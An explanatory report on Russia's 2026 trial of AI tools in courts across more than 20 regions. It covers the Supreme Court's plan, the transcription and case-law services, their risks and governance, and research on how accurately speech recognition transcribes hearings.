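# Russia's trial of AI in courts across more than 20 regions

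## What was announced, and the courts it concerns

Courts in more than 20 Russian regions are testing artificial intelligence (AI). The tools search case law, look for errors in court documents and write up hearings, while judges still decide every case. The Supreme Court of the Russian Federation, the highest court for civil, criminal, administrative and commercial cases, directs the trial. On 3 September 2026, its chairman, Igor Krasnov, approved the plan behind the trial, the Concept for introducing AI into court proceedings. Most public information about the trial comes from the Supreme Court and Russian state media.

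### The statement of October 2026

Krasnov described the trial to the state news agency TASS during a working visit to China, and Russian media carried the statement on 24 October 2026. The use of AI in courts was one subject of the visit. РАПСИ's *Краснов изучил опыт Китая по внедрению ИИ в судебную деятельность* (2026) reports that his hosts at the Shanghai High People's Court showed him practical examples.

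Krasnov said that testing is going ahead in stages and named four of the regions: the city of Moscow, the surrounding Moscow region, Vologda in the north-west and Amur in the Far East. According to a longer quotation from him in RT на русском's *Краснов рассказал о тестировании моделей ИИ в судах десятков российских регионов* (2026), the courts try out particular tools and check how reliable they are before using them, and judges must take training in the meantime.

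The tasks he listed include searching and analysing case law and the Supreme Court's legal positions, which are its published interpretations of the law that it expects lower courts to follow, and finding contradictions and errors in court documents. Both are tasks for a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse text. Such a model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time, and this procedure alone does not check whether the answer is true. The model can therefore hallucinate, meaning it presents false content as fact, such as a court ruling that does not exist. *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026), in the government newspaper Российская газета, reports that the Supreme Court has included hallucinations in its risk matrix for the project.

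The remaining task is to automate the hearing record (in Russian, *protokol*), the official written account of a court session. Appeals can depend on what it contains. The main technique is speech recognition, which converts recorded speech into text. It tends to make mistakes when people talk over one another or a name is unfamiliar.

Krasnov also said that a human being will still weigh the evidence and decide the case, according to Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект начали тестировать в судах более 20 регионов России* (2026). Телеканал «Звезда»'s *В России все суды подключат к ИИ-сервисам* (2026) adds that someone must check and confirm every result the AI produces. A day later, he told the business daily Коммерсантъ that AI should save the judge's time and not replace judicial discretion, as reported in its *Краснов рассказал, как ИИ может помогать судьям* (2026). In the newspaper's full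 interview, *«Судья должен обладать способностью не соглашаться с искусственным интеллектом»* (2026), he said that a judge must be able to disagree with AI. On 1 December he told the heads of regional courts that the judge always has the last word, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *Технологии ИИ призваны лишь экономить время судей, заявил Краснов* (2026).

These rules all concern who decides. How much a judge can check in practice depends on the time available, which in turn depends on the workload of the Russian courts.

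Krasnov also promised every court in the country access to specialised AI services "in the medium term", according to *Проработка моделей ИИ идет в судах уже более 20 регионов РФ* (Верпета, 2026), published on the website of the state broadcaster's news channel. He gave no date, but three weeks earlier Российская газета had given the second quarter of 2027. Krasnov did not explain the vaguer wording, which may or may not mean a delay.

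The four outlets carried the same statement, so their reports count as one source. None of the reports names a court, specifies which level of court is taking part or gives an error rate for any tool.

### What is running and what is planned

Transcription is the trial's most visible result so far. Courts in the first ten regions used AI to transcribe more than 6,900 hours of audio, according to Российская газета. That figure does not measure the transcripts' accuracy.

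Courts also use language models, though the scale is less clear. In early September, Krasnov told a meeting of chief justices from the BRICS countries that four language models were being tested in the regions and were learning from the Supreme Court's legal positions and leading judgments. РИА Новости's report of the speech, *Российские суды начали применять четыре разные модели ИИ, заявил Краснов* (2026), gives no figures for how many judges used the models or how often. In December, РИА Новости reported that the Supreme Court uses five models in its own work.

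Other tools were still being demonstrated at the end of the year. On 1 December the Supreme Court had a stand at AI Journey, an annual conference that the bank Sber organises. The court's press service called the tools on display "prototypes", according to РАПСИ's *ВС представил разработки по внедрению ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026). They worked with case files, searched and analysed legal positions, and automated routine operations. Visitors could also see how AI might help members of the public who want to bring a case.

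The tool for searching legal positions was therefore described in October as being tested in regional courts and in December as a prototype at an exhibition. Both can be true if the regions are testing early versions or the exhibition showed newer ones. Still, the difference is a reason not to read too much into "testing" for tasks other than transcription.

All courts are to get access later. A planned national system called Digital Justice is to combine the courts' online services and AI tools and connect them to the state services portal. What Krasnov called agent systems, AI that carries out a chain of steps by itself, are further off. The Supreme Court is only studying whether it can use them safely, Коммерсантъ reported.

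### The courts and their chairman

Most Russians who go to court appear before a justice of the peace, the judge of the lowest court. These judges sit alone and handle small claims, minor offences and payment orders. Regional governments pay for their offices, staff and equipment, which helps explain why a rich city such as Moscow could give its justices new software years before other regions did.

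District courts, one level up, hear most of the more serious civil and criminal cases, as well as appeals from the justices of the peace. Regional courts, which are called "supreme courts" in republics, hear appeals from the district courts and try some of the most serious crimes. Above them are courts of cassation, each covering several regions, which review judgments that have already taken effect.

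Disputes between businesses go to a separate branch, the commercial courts. These are state courts with their own appeal levels, although their Russian name, *arbitrazh*, suggests private arbitration. They resolved more than 1.8 million economic disputes in 2025, over a quarter of which concerned bankruptcy. The Supreme Court is the highest court for both branches. It hears a small share of cases, and its legal positions guide how lower courts decide the rest.

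Krasnov has led that court since September 2025. He was Prosecutor General from 2020 to 2025, and before that he was a senior official of the Investigative Committee, the agency that investigates serious crime.

The Supreme Court chairman delivered his first annual report, Верховный Суд РФ's *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год* (2026), on 19 February 2026 with President Putin present. He complained that courts still decide similar cases differently and sometimes flatly contradict the Supreme Court's interpretations. In the September speech that РИА Новости covered, he said an important task of the new AI models is to make court practice uniform and judgments more predictable. The trial is therefore meant to improve consistency as well as save time, and a tool could achieve one without the other.

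### Twenty minutes a case

The official argument for AI starts with workload. Russian courts dealt with more than 34 million cases of all kinds in 2025, Krasnov said in the February report. Justices of the peace had an average of 490 cases a month each. That average counts only justices "actually working", so vacancies among them raise it. At the start of 2026, more than 3,500 posts for justices of the peace and federal judges were vacant.

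With about 21 working days in a month, 490 cases come to roughly 23 a day, or about 20 minutes each in an eight-hour day. That time has to cover reading the file, holding any hearing, and writing the ruling.

Many of the 23 cases in the daily average are payment orders, which need no hearing. A creditor, often a utility company, applies with documents that show the debt, and the judge reads them and issues the order without summoning anyone. The debtor can then have it cancelled by objecting within a short period. Each order may take a few minutes. If, for illustration, 18 of the day's 23 cases were payment orders that took five minutes each, they would take an hour and a half in total, leaving nearly 80 minutes for each of the other five cases. Krasnov gave no breakdown, so the real share of payment orders could be well above or below this.

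The difficulty of checking a tool's output differs between the two kinds of case. Payment orders are short, repetitive and numerous, and a judge who spends five minutes on each has little time to catch a wrong name or sum in a draft produced by software. Such errors already occur without AI. In the same report, Krasnov said that courts handle applications for payment orders late, and that numerous errors then keep the orders from being enforced. Checking the record of a contested hearing properly means listening to the recording again.

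Krasnov said that a perfunctory approach to mass categories of cases is often the direct result of overload, and he accused courts of frequently rubber-stamping decisions on pre-trial detention. Российская газета wrote of a "conveyor" model of justice in a number of regions, where deadlines and performance figures take priority over the substance of the case. As a sign of stable quality, Krasnov said that higher courts overturn or change no more than 5% of rulings. This is weak evidence for the mass cases, since a bad payment order that nobody contests never reaches a higher court.

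The courts' caseload was already falling before the trial could have affected it. Civil cases dropped by almost 23% in 2025, or 6.8 million, and administrative cases by 33%, or 1.7 million. Krasnov attributed this partly to a legal change that has allowed the state to collect tax debts from individuals without going to court since November 2025. Any later claim that AI reduced the workload will have to exclude the effect of such changes.

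### AI in Russian courts before 2026

Some courts had automated parts of their work long before the Concept. The justices of the peace in Moscow went furthest, and Российская газета lists their tools year by year. Audio and video recording of hearings began in 2019, and a system for keeping track of fines followed in 2020. In 2021 the justices received a document builder, in 2023 a voice assistant, and in 2024 a system that drafts documents in administrative cases and puts names into the right grammatical form. (Russian surnames change their endings with their role in the sentence, so a template cannot simply paste them in.)

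Some of these systems may not be AI in any strict sense, though the newspaper describes them all as AI at work "for several years". A camera can record a hearing without AI, and a document builder may only fill in the blanks in a form. The difference matters because a language model can make up facts, whereas the mistakes from filling in a form are predictable.

In May 2025 the Council of Judges, the judges' self-governing body, made a much broader claim. Viktor Momotov, then its chairman, told a plenary session that a third of Russian courts had begun to introduce AI. He based this on an analytical report by a working group that the council's presidium had set up only the month before. *Треть судов в России уже начала внедрять системы искусственного интеллекта в работу*, a short item from the minor outlet www1.ru, gives the exact figure as 35% and applies it to "courts and councils of judges".

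According to the item, courts in Bashkortostan, Tatarstan, Vladimir and Irkutsk were using neural networks to recognise speech and draft hearing records. The Vologda Regional Court had gone further, using AI to draft court orders, analyse documents and write brief conclusions. Momotov said then, as Krasnov says now, that a robot may prepare materials but only a judge decides.

The figures for 2025 (a third of all courts) and 2026 ("more than 20 regions") measure different things. The 2025 figure covers institutions, including some that decide no cases, and any AI technology a court reported, whoever supplied it. The 2026 figure covers regions taking part in the Supreme Court's trial, and a region can be listed even if only a handful of its courts take part. Российская газета listed 21 regions in October 2026, less than a quarter of the 89 that Russia counts as its own, but this does not necessarily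 mean that fewer courts use AI. Vologda and Irkutsk appear in both accounts, while Bashkortostan, Tatarstan and Vladimir, which all used AI in 2025, are missing from the 2026 list. Courts can evidently use AI outside the trial, and a court that joins the trial may have been using it for years.

Krasnov spent only a few sentences on AI in the February report. He said it can process large bodies of data and generate documents, but introducing it is not an end in itself. He said more about documents that already arrive electronically. In 2025 the federal courts of general jurisdiction received over 12.5 million electronic submissions and the commercial courts over 17.5 million. He instructed the Supreme Court's staff and the Judicial Department, which administers the courts, to draw up a staged plan for extending the available technology. Just over six months later he signed the Concept.

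## How the trial is organised

Krasnov issued the Concept as Supreme Court order No. 59-П, and the court published it on its website. Некрасова (2026), in *Правосудие в один клик*, an article for the legal information service ГАРАНТ, calls it long and general, but very detailed on goals, principles and areas of work. The chairman can order court staff to introduce particular systems, but he cannot amend the procedural codes, which are federal laws. The rules on who keeps a hearing record and who signs a ruling therefore stay the same until parliament changes them.

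### Principles and scope

The Concept puts in writing Krasnov's rule that a human always decides. Ананьева (2026) reports in *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ как инструмент для работы* that it also commits the courts to preferring Russian technology and introducing the services in phases.

Тюлюбаева (2026) reports in *Судьям помогут нейросети* that Krasnov proposed similar principles at the September meeting of BRICS chief justices, as common ethical rules for AI in courts. The rules would protect the judge's independence, make the grounds of a decision transparent and forbid courts to leave the final judgment to an algorithm. Transparent grounds are hard to get from a language model because it can write plausible reasons for almost any answer, and those may not be what led it to that answer. The judge therefore has to supply the grounds, or at least test the ones in a draft.

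The planned use of AI is much wider than the present trial. CNews's *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026), citing the business outlet РБК, reports that judges are to use AI at every stage of a case, from filing to enforcement and review by higher courts. Парламентская газета's *Более 95% судей в России начнут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that more than 95% of judges are to use it regularly by 2030.

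### The planned services

Denis Kunev, the Supreme Court judge in charge of the project, described most of the services at Kazan Digital Week, a technology forum, and РАПСИ reported the speech on 29 October. The table also shows how far each service had got by early December 2026.

| Service | Main users | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that check an application before filing | Applicants | A tool to help applicants was on show at AI Journey |
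| Speech recognition and draft hearing records | Court secretaries and judges | On trial in 21 regions |
| Search of case law and legal positions | Judges | On trial, number of regions unknown; prototype at AI Journey |
| Summaries of large case files, search for contradictions | Judges | Krasnov listed finding contradictions among the tasks on trial; prototype for case files at AI Journey |
| Reference material on similar cases and sentences | Judges | Planned |
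| Draft rulings and checks of their logic | Judges | Planned; Vologda was already drafting court orders with AI in 2025 |
| Analysis of recurring errors and reasons for reversal | Supreme Court | Planned |

The prompts for applicants are the simplest of these. Courts refuse or return many applications on formal grounds, such as a missing document or the wrong choice of court. Kunev gave the example of a claim for money, where the service could flag that the claimant has not attached proof of first sending the debtor a demand, check the court fee and suggest another look at which court has jurisdiction. The claimant could then correct the papers before filing them. Much of this needs no language model. An ordinary program can calculate the fee from a formula, for example. A model helps with less regular tasks, such as recognising that a scanned postal receipt is the missing proof.

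Российская газета reports that AI is also to help people assess the prospects of their case, a more ambitious service for the public. A wrong forecast may never be discovered, unlike a wrong fee, which comes to light when the court rejects the payment. Someone who is told that a good claim is hopeless may not file it, and then no judge will see it. People would also be unusually likely to trust a forecast if it came from the courts themselves.

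The most concrete plan for judges is a tool for cases with very large files. It is to summarise each side's arguments and point out contradictions, and it must cite the document and passage every time. If two documents give different dates for the same obligation, the tool shows the judge both. Kunev said that only the judge decides whether the difference matters. The citations make reported contradictions much faster to check, but they don't help the judge find any that the tool misses.

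The reference material raises a harder problem in criminal cases, where it is to cover the permissible range of punishment. Kunev said the material is an opinion, not an instruction from the system, and that how often a sentence was given in past cases is no reason to impose it on a particular person. That rule is legally sound, but judges now see the usual sentence on the screen even when they depart from it.

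The last service in the table is more for the Supreme Court than for individual judges. It would use AI to group the reasons higher courts overturn rulings and to find the questions on which lower courts need guidance. Krasnov told Коммерсантъ that it could also help find regional differences in court practice. Kunev said the aim is to study trends, not to assess a particular judge's work by a single indicator. This does not rule out assessing a judge by several indicators, and the same data could be used to do so.

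### Risks and safeguards

A risk matrix normally lists each risk with its likelihood and the harm it would do, and pairs the serious ones with a countermeasure. Российская газета names only one entry in the court's matrix, hallucinations, and gives no ratings. The ratings would show which failures the court considers bad enough to stop a tool.

According to a second report by РАПСИ, Kunev said the tools are to work from official sources to counter hallucinations. He said every document the AI cites must also be checked to confirm that it exists, contains what the AI attributes to it and answers the question. He did not say whether software or a person would do the checking. If the judge has to do it, it will take up some of the time the tool saves.

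To protect against cyberattacks, the court plans to keep its AI services in a closed network, forbid the transfer of data to public clouds and log every user's interactions with the system. An investigator could later use the log to find out whether a false statement in a ruling came from the AI or from the judge. The log would also show whoever holds it how each judge works, including what the judge asked, which drafts the judge accepted and how quickly. Kunev said the log is meant for later oversight, but РАПСИ does not report who may read it or how long the court will keep it.

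### Ten regions, then eleven more

The fullest list of regions comes from a newspaper in St Petersburg, Санкт-Петербургские ведомости, whose report Российская газета carried on 2 October.

| Stage | Regions |
|---|---|
| First stage (10) | St Petersburg, Leningrad region, Karelia, Vologda, Moscow region, Tambov, Belgorod, Ulyanovsk, Irkutsk, Amur |
| Second stage, starting in autumn 2026 (11 more) | Ivanovo, Chuvashia, Udmurtia, Orenburg, Tyumen, Kemerovo, Altai Krai, Krasnodar Krai, Dagestan, Crimea, Sevastopol |

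The official figure of "more than 20" regions includes Crimea and Sevastopol, which Russia annexed in 2014 but which are internationally recognised as part of Ukraine. Russia's courts there apply Russian law. Without these two, the list has 19 regions.

The city of Moscow is not on the list, although Krasnov named it on 24 October. The surrounding Moscow region is listed, but it is a separate region with its own courts. The city may have joined after 2 October, which would bring the total to 22. Alternatively, Krasnov may have meant the older software used by Moscow's justices of the peace. "More than 20" fits both 21 and 22, so it doesn't show whether the city joined.

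In his speech, Kunev gave the figure of 21 regions only for the system that recognises speech and drafts the hearing record. For the language models, Krasnov spoke only of "Russian regions" and Tyulyubaeva wrote of several, so the models may be running in far fewer than 21. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Krasnov said that the trial relieves secretaries of transcription and lets judges analyse cases and compare rulings with the Supreme Court's legal positions, but he did not say that every region does both.

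The choice of regions also affects what the trial can show. The first ten include rich and well-equipped places such as St Petersburg, and at least two regions, Vologda and Irkutsk, whose courts had used AI before. If the organisers picked courts that were ready or keen, the results will look better than what an understaffed court would get from the same software later. The second group widens the range of conditions. Dagestan, for example, has many native languages, and a speech recogniser that works well in Vologda may do worse with the accents and names heard in Dagestan's courts.

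### The models

The regions were testing four language models on 5 September. The Supreme Court itself was using five on 29 September, according to a statement by Krasnov that РАПСИ reported. He did not name the models or their makers, so the five may include the four from the regions, or the court may have its own set.

The preference for Russian technology narrows the list of possible suppliers. The bank Sber, which makes the GigaChat models, and the internet company Yandex, which makes YandexGPT, are both plausible, but this is a guess based on the market rather than on evidence from the trial. A product described as Russian may also be built on a foreign model, because a Russian company can download one whose files are public, train it further on Russian texts and offer the result as its own.

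Kunev's condition of a closed network further limits the choice of models, because it rules out any that run only on their makers' public servers. The courts need a model that they can install on their own machines, or a supplier that will set up separate machines for them. Kunev did not say who would own the machines or where they would be kept. He was describing what the court intends, so it is unclear whether the models now being tested already run this way.

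Knowing the models' names would allow outsiders to test them on questions of Russian law and compare the results with the court's. Knowing how the court divides the models among the regions would help just as much. The court can compare the four models directly if judges in every region put the same questions to all of them. If each region has only one model, differences in results could also come from the cases, the equipment or the judges' experience.

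Krasnov's statement that the models learn from court practice, which РИА Новости reported, is ambiguous too. He could have meant either of two techniques.

In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on the texts, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts them better. The model picks up the court's vocabulary and typical reasoning, but it doesn't record which ruling a statement came from. When the Supreme Court changes a legal position, the developers have to train the model again, and traces of the old position may remain.

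In retrieval-augmented generation, developers can leave the model unchanged and keep the rulings in a searchable store. When a judge asks a question, a search program picks out passages that seem relevant, and the model writes its answer from them. The judge can open the ruling that the answer cites. When a legal position changes, developers only have to add the new document to the store and remove the old one. The weak point is that the search can miss the right ruling, and the model then answers from the wrong one or from what it learned in training.

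Kunev's description fits retrieval better, since he spoke of tools that work from official sources and cite documents a judge can check. But developers often combine the two techniques, and neither he nor Krasnov specified the method.

### Who runs the project

The Centre of Judicial Competences in the Field of Artificial Intelligence (the AI centre), a new unit at the Supreme Court, carries out the Concept. Kunev heads the centre. Ananyeva reports that he previously ran the information and analysis department at the Prosecutor General's Office, which Krasnov led until 2025. The two officials most responsible for AI in the courts therefore both came from the office that prosecutes criminal cases there.

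The AI centre develops the projects, looks for practices worth spreading, assesses the risks, and deals with universities and software companies. It therefore both promotes the tools and judges how well they work. Its staff have the advantage of knowing the courts, but they also have a reason to want good results. Ананьева and Тюлюбаева both describe the centre's duties, and neither mentions an outside evaluator.

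The Judicial Department pays for and equips the federal courts, so software for a district court has to fit the department's systems and budget. Regional governments equip the justices of the peace, so an order from Moscow can give these justices the right to use a service but can't supply the microphones and computers it needs.

Sberbank has a visible but undefined role. On 28 October its Corporate University hosted a session for the Supreme Court on the practical use of AI, according to the court's website. Krasnov and the bank's chief executive, Herman Gref, attended, along with judges, heads of lower courts and staff of the Judicial Department. Gref spoke about AI worldwide and Kunev about its introduction in the courts. The participants then tried AI products on work tasks. AI Journey, where the court showed its prototypes a month later, is also a Sber event, though RAPSI notes that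 other Russian technology companies support it.

None of this proves that Sberbank supplies a model to the courts. A bank can train officials and rent out exhibition space without a software contract. If it does supply one, the courts will face a conflict of interest, because Sberbank is also a major lender that goes to court to recover debts. A tool that searches case law or drafts payment orders would then come from a party that benefits from such orders. The closed network would keep Sberbank from seeing judges' queries only if its own staff had no access to the network.

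The session also covered AI agents, which the Supreme Court is still only studying. Krasnov announced no date for introducing them. Sberbank's experts described how public authorities use agents. Unlike a search tool, which answers one question at a time, an agent could receive an application, check the fee, write to the applicant about a missing document and register the case when the reply arrived. If it misread the first document, every later step would build on the mistake. The rule that a person confirms each result would also be harder to apply, because the court would have to decide whether someone approves every step or only the outcome.

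### Digital Justice, the budget and the timetable

The trial is to become part of Digital Justice, Тюлюбаева reports. The main change for users would be a single route, in which a person could file a claim through the state services portal, with prompts on the way, and the judge's tools could then read the same electronic file. Part of the basis for this already exists, as district courts issued more than half of their writs of execution (the documents that allow a judgment to be enforced) electronically in the first half of 2026, according to Судебный департамент figures in Российская газета. However, a fault in a shared service would affect every court at once, a risk that separate pilots do not have.

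CNews reports that the budget for the Concept has not been specified. The closed network needs servers, and courts need training for judges and staff and recording equipment good enough for speech recognition. Without a budget figure, nobody outside the court can compare the hours saved with the money spent, or tell whether the poorer regions will get enough to take part.

According to Российская газета, all courts are to have access by the second quarter of 2027. If that date is right, the Supreme Court has to connect the other 68 regions by the end of June 2027 at the latest, about nine months after the second stage began. This is feasible if "access" means a login to a central service, but much less likely if every courtroom needs new microphones and every judge has to take a course.

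Krasnov's "medium term" gives the court a more flexible deadline than the 2027 date published by Российская газета. Neither he nor the newspaper mentioned a minimum accuracy that a tool must reach before the next regions receive it. The newspaper published the date as the second stage was beginning, so the court had planned the national rollout before the eleven new regions could have produced any results.

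## Turning hearings into written records

Court secretaries in Russia can spend hours typing up the audio of a hearing. In June 2026, on a visit to Belarus, Krasnov said ten regions were piloting Russian-made programs to free secretaries from this work, РАПСИ reported. The transcript goes into the hearing record, so its accuracy matters to anyone who later appeals.

### What the law requires

Under Russia's procedural codes, a secretary or a judge's assistant keeps the written record of a hearing. It lists who was present, what the parties requested and how the judge ruled on each request, and it sets out the testimony. The Criminal Procedure Code requires a detailed account of testimony, including the questions and answers, but not every word. The secretary and the presiding judge sign the record.

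Courts of general jurisdiction have had to make audio recordings of hearings since September 2019, the year Moscow's justices of the peace began recording. Closed criminal hearings are an exception, so there is no audio for a speech recogniser to transcribe, and the secretary still writes the record from notes. In the commercial courts, the audio is the main record and the written one is a brief supplement, so a transcript would give the parties a full text of the hearing, which they don't currently get.

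A party who finds a mistake has only a few days to file remarks on the record. The judge who signed the record decides whether the remarks are right. Even if the judge rejects them, they stay in the case file, where a higher court can read them.

An appeal court often decides without rehearing every witness, so it depends on the case file. If the record omits a lawyer's request to call a witness, the lawyer will struggle to show that the judge wrongly refused it. Courts of first instance and appeal consult the written record, not the audio, on procedural questions, according to Piter.tv's *В судах Петербурга начали тестировать искусственный интеллект для подготовки протоколов* (2026). If there is no record at all, the higher court must overturn even an otherwise correct judgment.

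Records also come late, especially in busy courts. *Протокол в день заседания* (Толстикова, 2026) quotes the lawyer Natalya Summa, who told TASS that AI could produce a draft almost as soon as the hearing ends. That would help the parties as much as the court, because they could check the text while they still remember what people said. Summa added that a person must check the final version.

### From microphone to signature

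The quality of a transcript depends first on the microphones. A single microphone in the middle of the room picks up every voice along with echoes and rustling paper. Separate microphones for the judge, the lawyers and the witness stand give a cleaner signal. If the court stores each one as its own channel, the software can use the channel to identify who is speaking.

The recogniser then turns sound into text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that modern systems use a single model, trained on huge numbers of recordings with their transcripts, to map audio directly to the most probable sequence of words. This preference for probable sequences makes the output readable, but it can also lead the model to replace an unusual phrase with a more common one that sounds similar.

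If all the voices are on one channel, another program has to separate the speakers, a step known as diarisation. The program compares short stretches of sound, groups those with similar voices and labels the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. Somebody still has to match the labels to the judge, the prosecutor and the witnesses.

To turn the transcript into a hearing record, a secretary or a language model has to cut repetitions, condense the testimony and put the requests and rulings into the official form. The secretary then checks the draft, and both the secretary and the judge sign it. Mistakes from earlier steps are hard to see in the draft. If the diarisation program attributed a prosecutor's sentence to the defence lawyer, the condensed version may still read well.

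The system that the ten regions began testing on 6 May is called UNICA-AI, according to Piter.tv, which cites the newspaper Деловой Петербург. Besides transcribing hearings, it can read handwriting, analyse requests for parole and draft procedural documents. Piter.tv does not mention whether the system separates speakers, and neither the Supreme Court nor the Judicial Department has described how the transcript becomes the draft record.

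### The 6,900 hours

The trial's only published result is the amount of audio, which Российская газета reported as more than 6,900 hours for the first ten regions. Толстикова adds that these hours come from a test in which the Judicial Department had participants try several platforms. If more than one platform transcribed the same recording, the total may count some hearings twice.

The figure averages only eight to nine hours of audio per region per day, which two busy courtrooms could produce. This average covers ten regions and the roughly 80 working days between 6 May and the end of August.

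It does not show how many words were wrong, how long secretaries took to correct them or how many parties objected to the finished records. Darya Lebedeva, head of the St Petersburg courts' press service, told Piter.tv that the city's courts are pleased with the platform and have sent their first conclusions to the Judicial Department. The department has not published those conclusions, which may contain accuracy figures.

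Whether the tool saves work depends on how long its text takes to correct. A person needs between four and ten hours to transcribe one hour of speech word for word, according to research that Harrington and colleagues cite. If a secretary used to spend five hours on a transcript and now spends two correcting the machine's text, the tool saves three hours. But it saves no time for a secretary who used to spend two hours writing a condensed record from notes and a few passages of the audio.

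Britain's Ministry of Justice publishes similar figures for Justice Transcribe, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings between probation officers and offenders. Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry gives the number of meetings and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy.

### What a word error rate measures

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. A person first makes a careful transcript of the recording, and a program compares the machine's version with it word by word. It counts substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an added word):

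word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

People speaking at 120 words a minute say 7,200 words in an hour. At a word error rate of 5%, the transcript of that hour has 360 errors, counting wrong, missing and added words. Because added words count as errors, a transcript can have more errors than there were spoken words, which puts the rate above 100%.

Word error rate gives every error the same weight. If a transcript of an hour of speech misspells a witness's surname 100 times and is otherwise perfect, its rate is about 1.4%. A transcript whose only error is to turn "I did not sign the contract" into "I did sign the contract" has a rate of about 0.014%, a hundred times lower, even though the missing "not" could decide the case and any reader can correct the surname. This mistake is easy to make in Russian because the word for "not", *не*, is one short syllable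 that speakers usually run into the next word without stress.

Harrington and colleagues studied how such errors affect meaning. They ran CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young British men, recorded in a quiet room with a microphone on each speaker. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. The original meaning was lost in 88.5% of the substitutions, though not always in a way that would matter. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, which at least helps a reader notice them.

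Other substitutions fitted the sentence, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Of all the substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning but read naturally and sounded like the original words. If the same proportions held for the hour with 360 errors, roughly 210 would be substitutions and more than 50 of those would be of this kind. Russian courtrooms may produce a different mix, but a secretary who reads the text without the audio has little chance of finding such errors.

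*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 systems transcribed exact values, such as identifiers and commands, in 300 English workplace recordings. A system's word error rate was a poor predictor of how well it preserved these values. The best system got every critical value right in 68.7% of the recordings. Many of the test's items, such as file paths, never come up in court, but case numbers and bank details do, and one wrong digit makes them useless.

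### Tests on Russian speech and in courtrooms

No published test covers Russian court hearings. The nearest evidence comes from general tests of Russian and from one study of hearings in India.

Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues (2026), in *GigaAM Multilingual*, tested a new model from SaluteDevices, a developer in Sber's group, on three sets of short Russian clips. They left out clips longer than 30 seconds and those whose transcripts contained digits. Court hearings last far longer and are full of dates, sums and article numbers. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pisets*, used seven recordings of Russian lectures, each 20 to 40 minutes long. They compared their own system, Pisets, with WhisperX, which is also built on Whisper, and then added loud background noise.

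*Slots Are Not Speakers* (Menon, Nethil and Manohar, 2026) uses four hearings of the Indian Supreme Court, three of them about five hours long. The speech was Indian English with some Hindi, and between 5 and 23 people spoke in each hearing. The paper's error rate also counts a word as wrong if it appears under the wrong speaker's name.

| Test | Material | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzmenko and colleagues, SaluteDevices model | Short Russian clips | 3.0–6.0% |
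| Kuzmenko and colleagues, Whisper | The same clips | 3.1–10.1% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, Pisets | Russian lectures | 10.7% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, WhisperX | The same lectures | 16.8% |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, two versions of Pisets | Lectures with loud noise added | 21–24% |
| Menon and colleagues, people marked who spoke when | Indian hearings | 15.9% |
| Menon and colleagues, improved speaker tracking | The same hearings | 24.4% |
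| Menon and colleagues, standard speaker tracking | The same hearings | 82.7% |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the languages, recordings and scoring differ. The 5% error rate in the example above is close to what a good system achieves on short clips, but the rate for a long hearing is likely to be higher. At the 10.7% that Pisets reached on lectures, the hour in the example would contain about 770 errors. Lectures are also easier to transcribe than hearings because one person does nearly all the talking.

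The rate was 82.7% because the standard diarisation program that Menon and colleagues used has four slots for speakers. When a fifth person speaks, the program puts that voice into a slot someone else has used, so the transcript merges two people. About 40% of the words ended up under the wrong speaker. The researchers added a second program that stores each voice and matches later speech to it, and the share fell to about 5%. However, in the one hearing with only five speakers, the second program made the speaker labels worse.

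A Russian criminal hearing can easily have more than four speakers, including a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a defendant, a victim and a witness. A court that buys a speech recogniser based on its word error rate could therefore get a transcript that has most of the words right but attributes many of them to the wrong people. Recording each speaker on a separate audio channel would avoid much of the problem.

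England's courts have at least announced a test of accuracy. According to the Law Gazette, the Ministry of Justice said in April 2026 that the courts service would check how well Justice Transcribe records proceedings in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. *Our Work*, from the ministry's Justice AI Unit, already calls the tool's transcription "accurate", which shows why a court should not rely on the developer's description.

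### Quiet voices, accents and other languages

Dictation systems that do equally well on clear speech can differ widely on whispered speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares such systems and reports error rates on clear English of 7.4% for Zoom's recogniser and 7.3% for GPT-Live. On whispered English, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live's only to 8.8%. Almost all of the difference came from missing words. A frightened witness may speak barely above a whisper, so a court needs to test a system on such voices as well as on lawyers used to public speaking.

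Names and accents cause transcription errors even with good equipment. Harrington and colleagues recorded speakers from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents, some of them from Punjabi-speaking families. The recogniser got "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13, and its errors included "less time" and "let's". A name that is correct on one page may therefore be wrong on the next. Courts can reduce the problem by giving the software a list of the names in the case file, if it accepts one.

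Other languages are even harder to transcribe. Whisper had error rates of 32% to 65% on Kazakh and above 100% on Uzbek in tests by Kuzmenko and colleagues. The SaluteDevices model, trained specifically for Central Asian languages, stayed below 16% on both. Many migrant workers in Russia speak these languages. They have the right to an interpreter, and the written record contains the interpreter's Russian. But the recording contains both languages, and a recogniser set to Russian may transcribe the Uzbek as Russian words that nobody spoke.

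In one encouraging result for Russia's regional languages, the SaluteDevices model had an error rate of 3.6% on Bashkir after training on 143 hours of the language. But the test used the same collection of short recordings as the training, and Bashkortostan is not on the published list of trial regions. Chuvashia, Udmurtia and Dagestan are on the list, but Kuzmenko and colleagues give no figures for their languages or for Russian spoken with local accents.

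### Invented and missing passages

A recogniser can also produce whole sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings transcribed by Whisper. Developers have since worked on the problem. Pisets, for instance, first filters out audio that contains no speech, because Whisper can turn noise into text. In the 65 minutes of audio that Harrington and colleagues tested, the only comparable error was a 15-word utterance that appeared twice.

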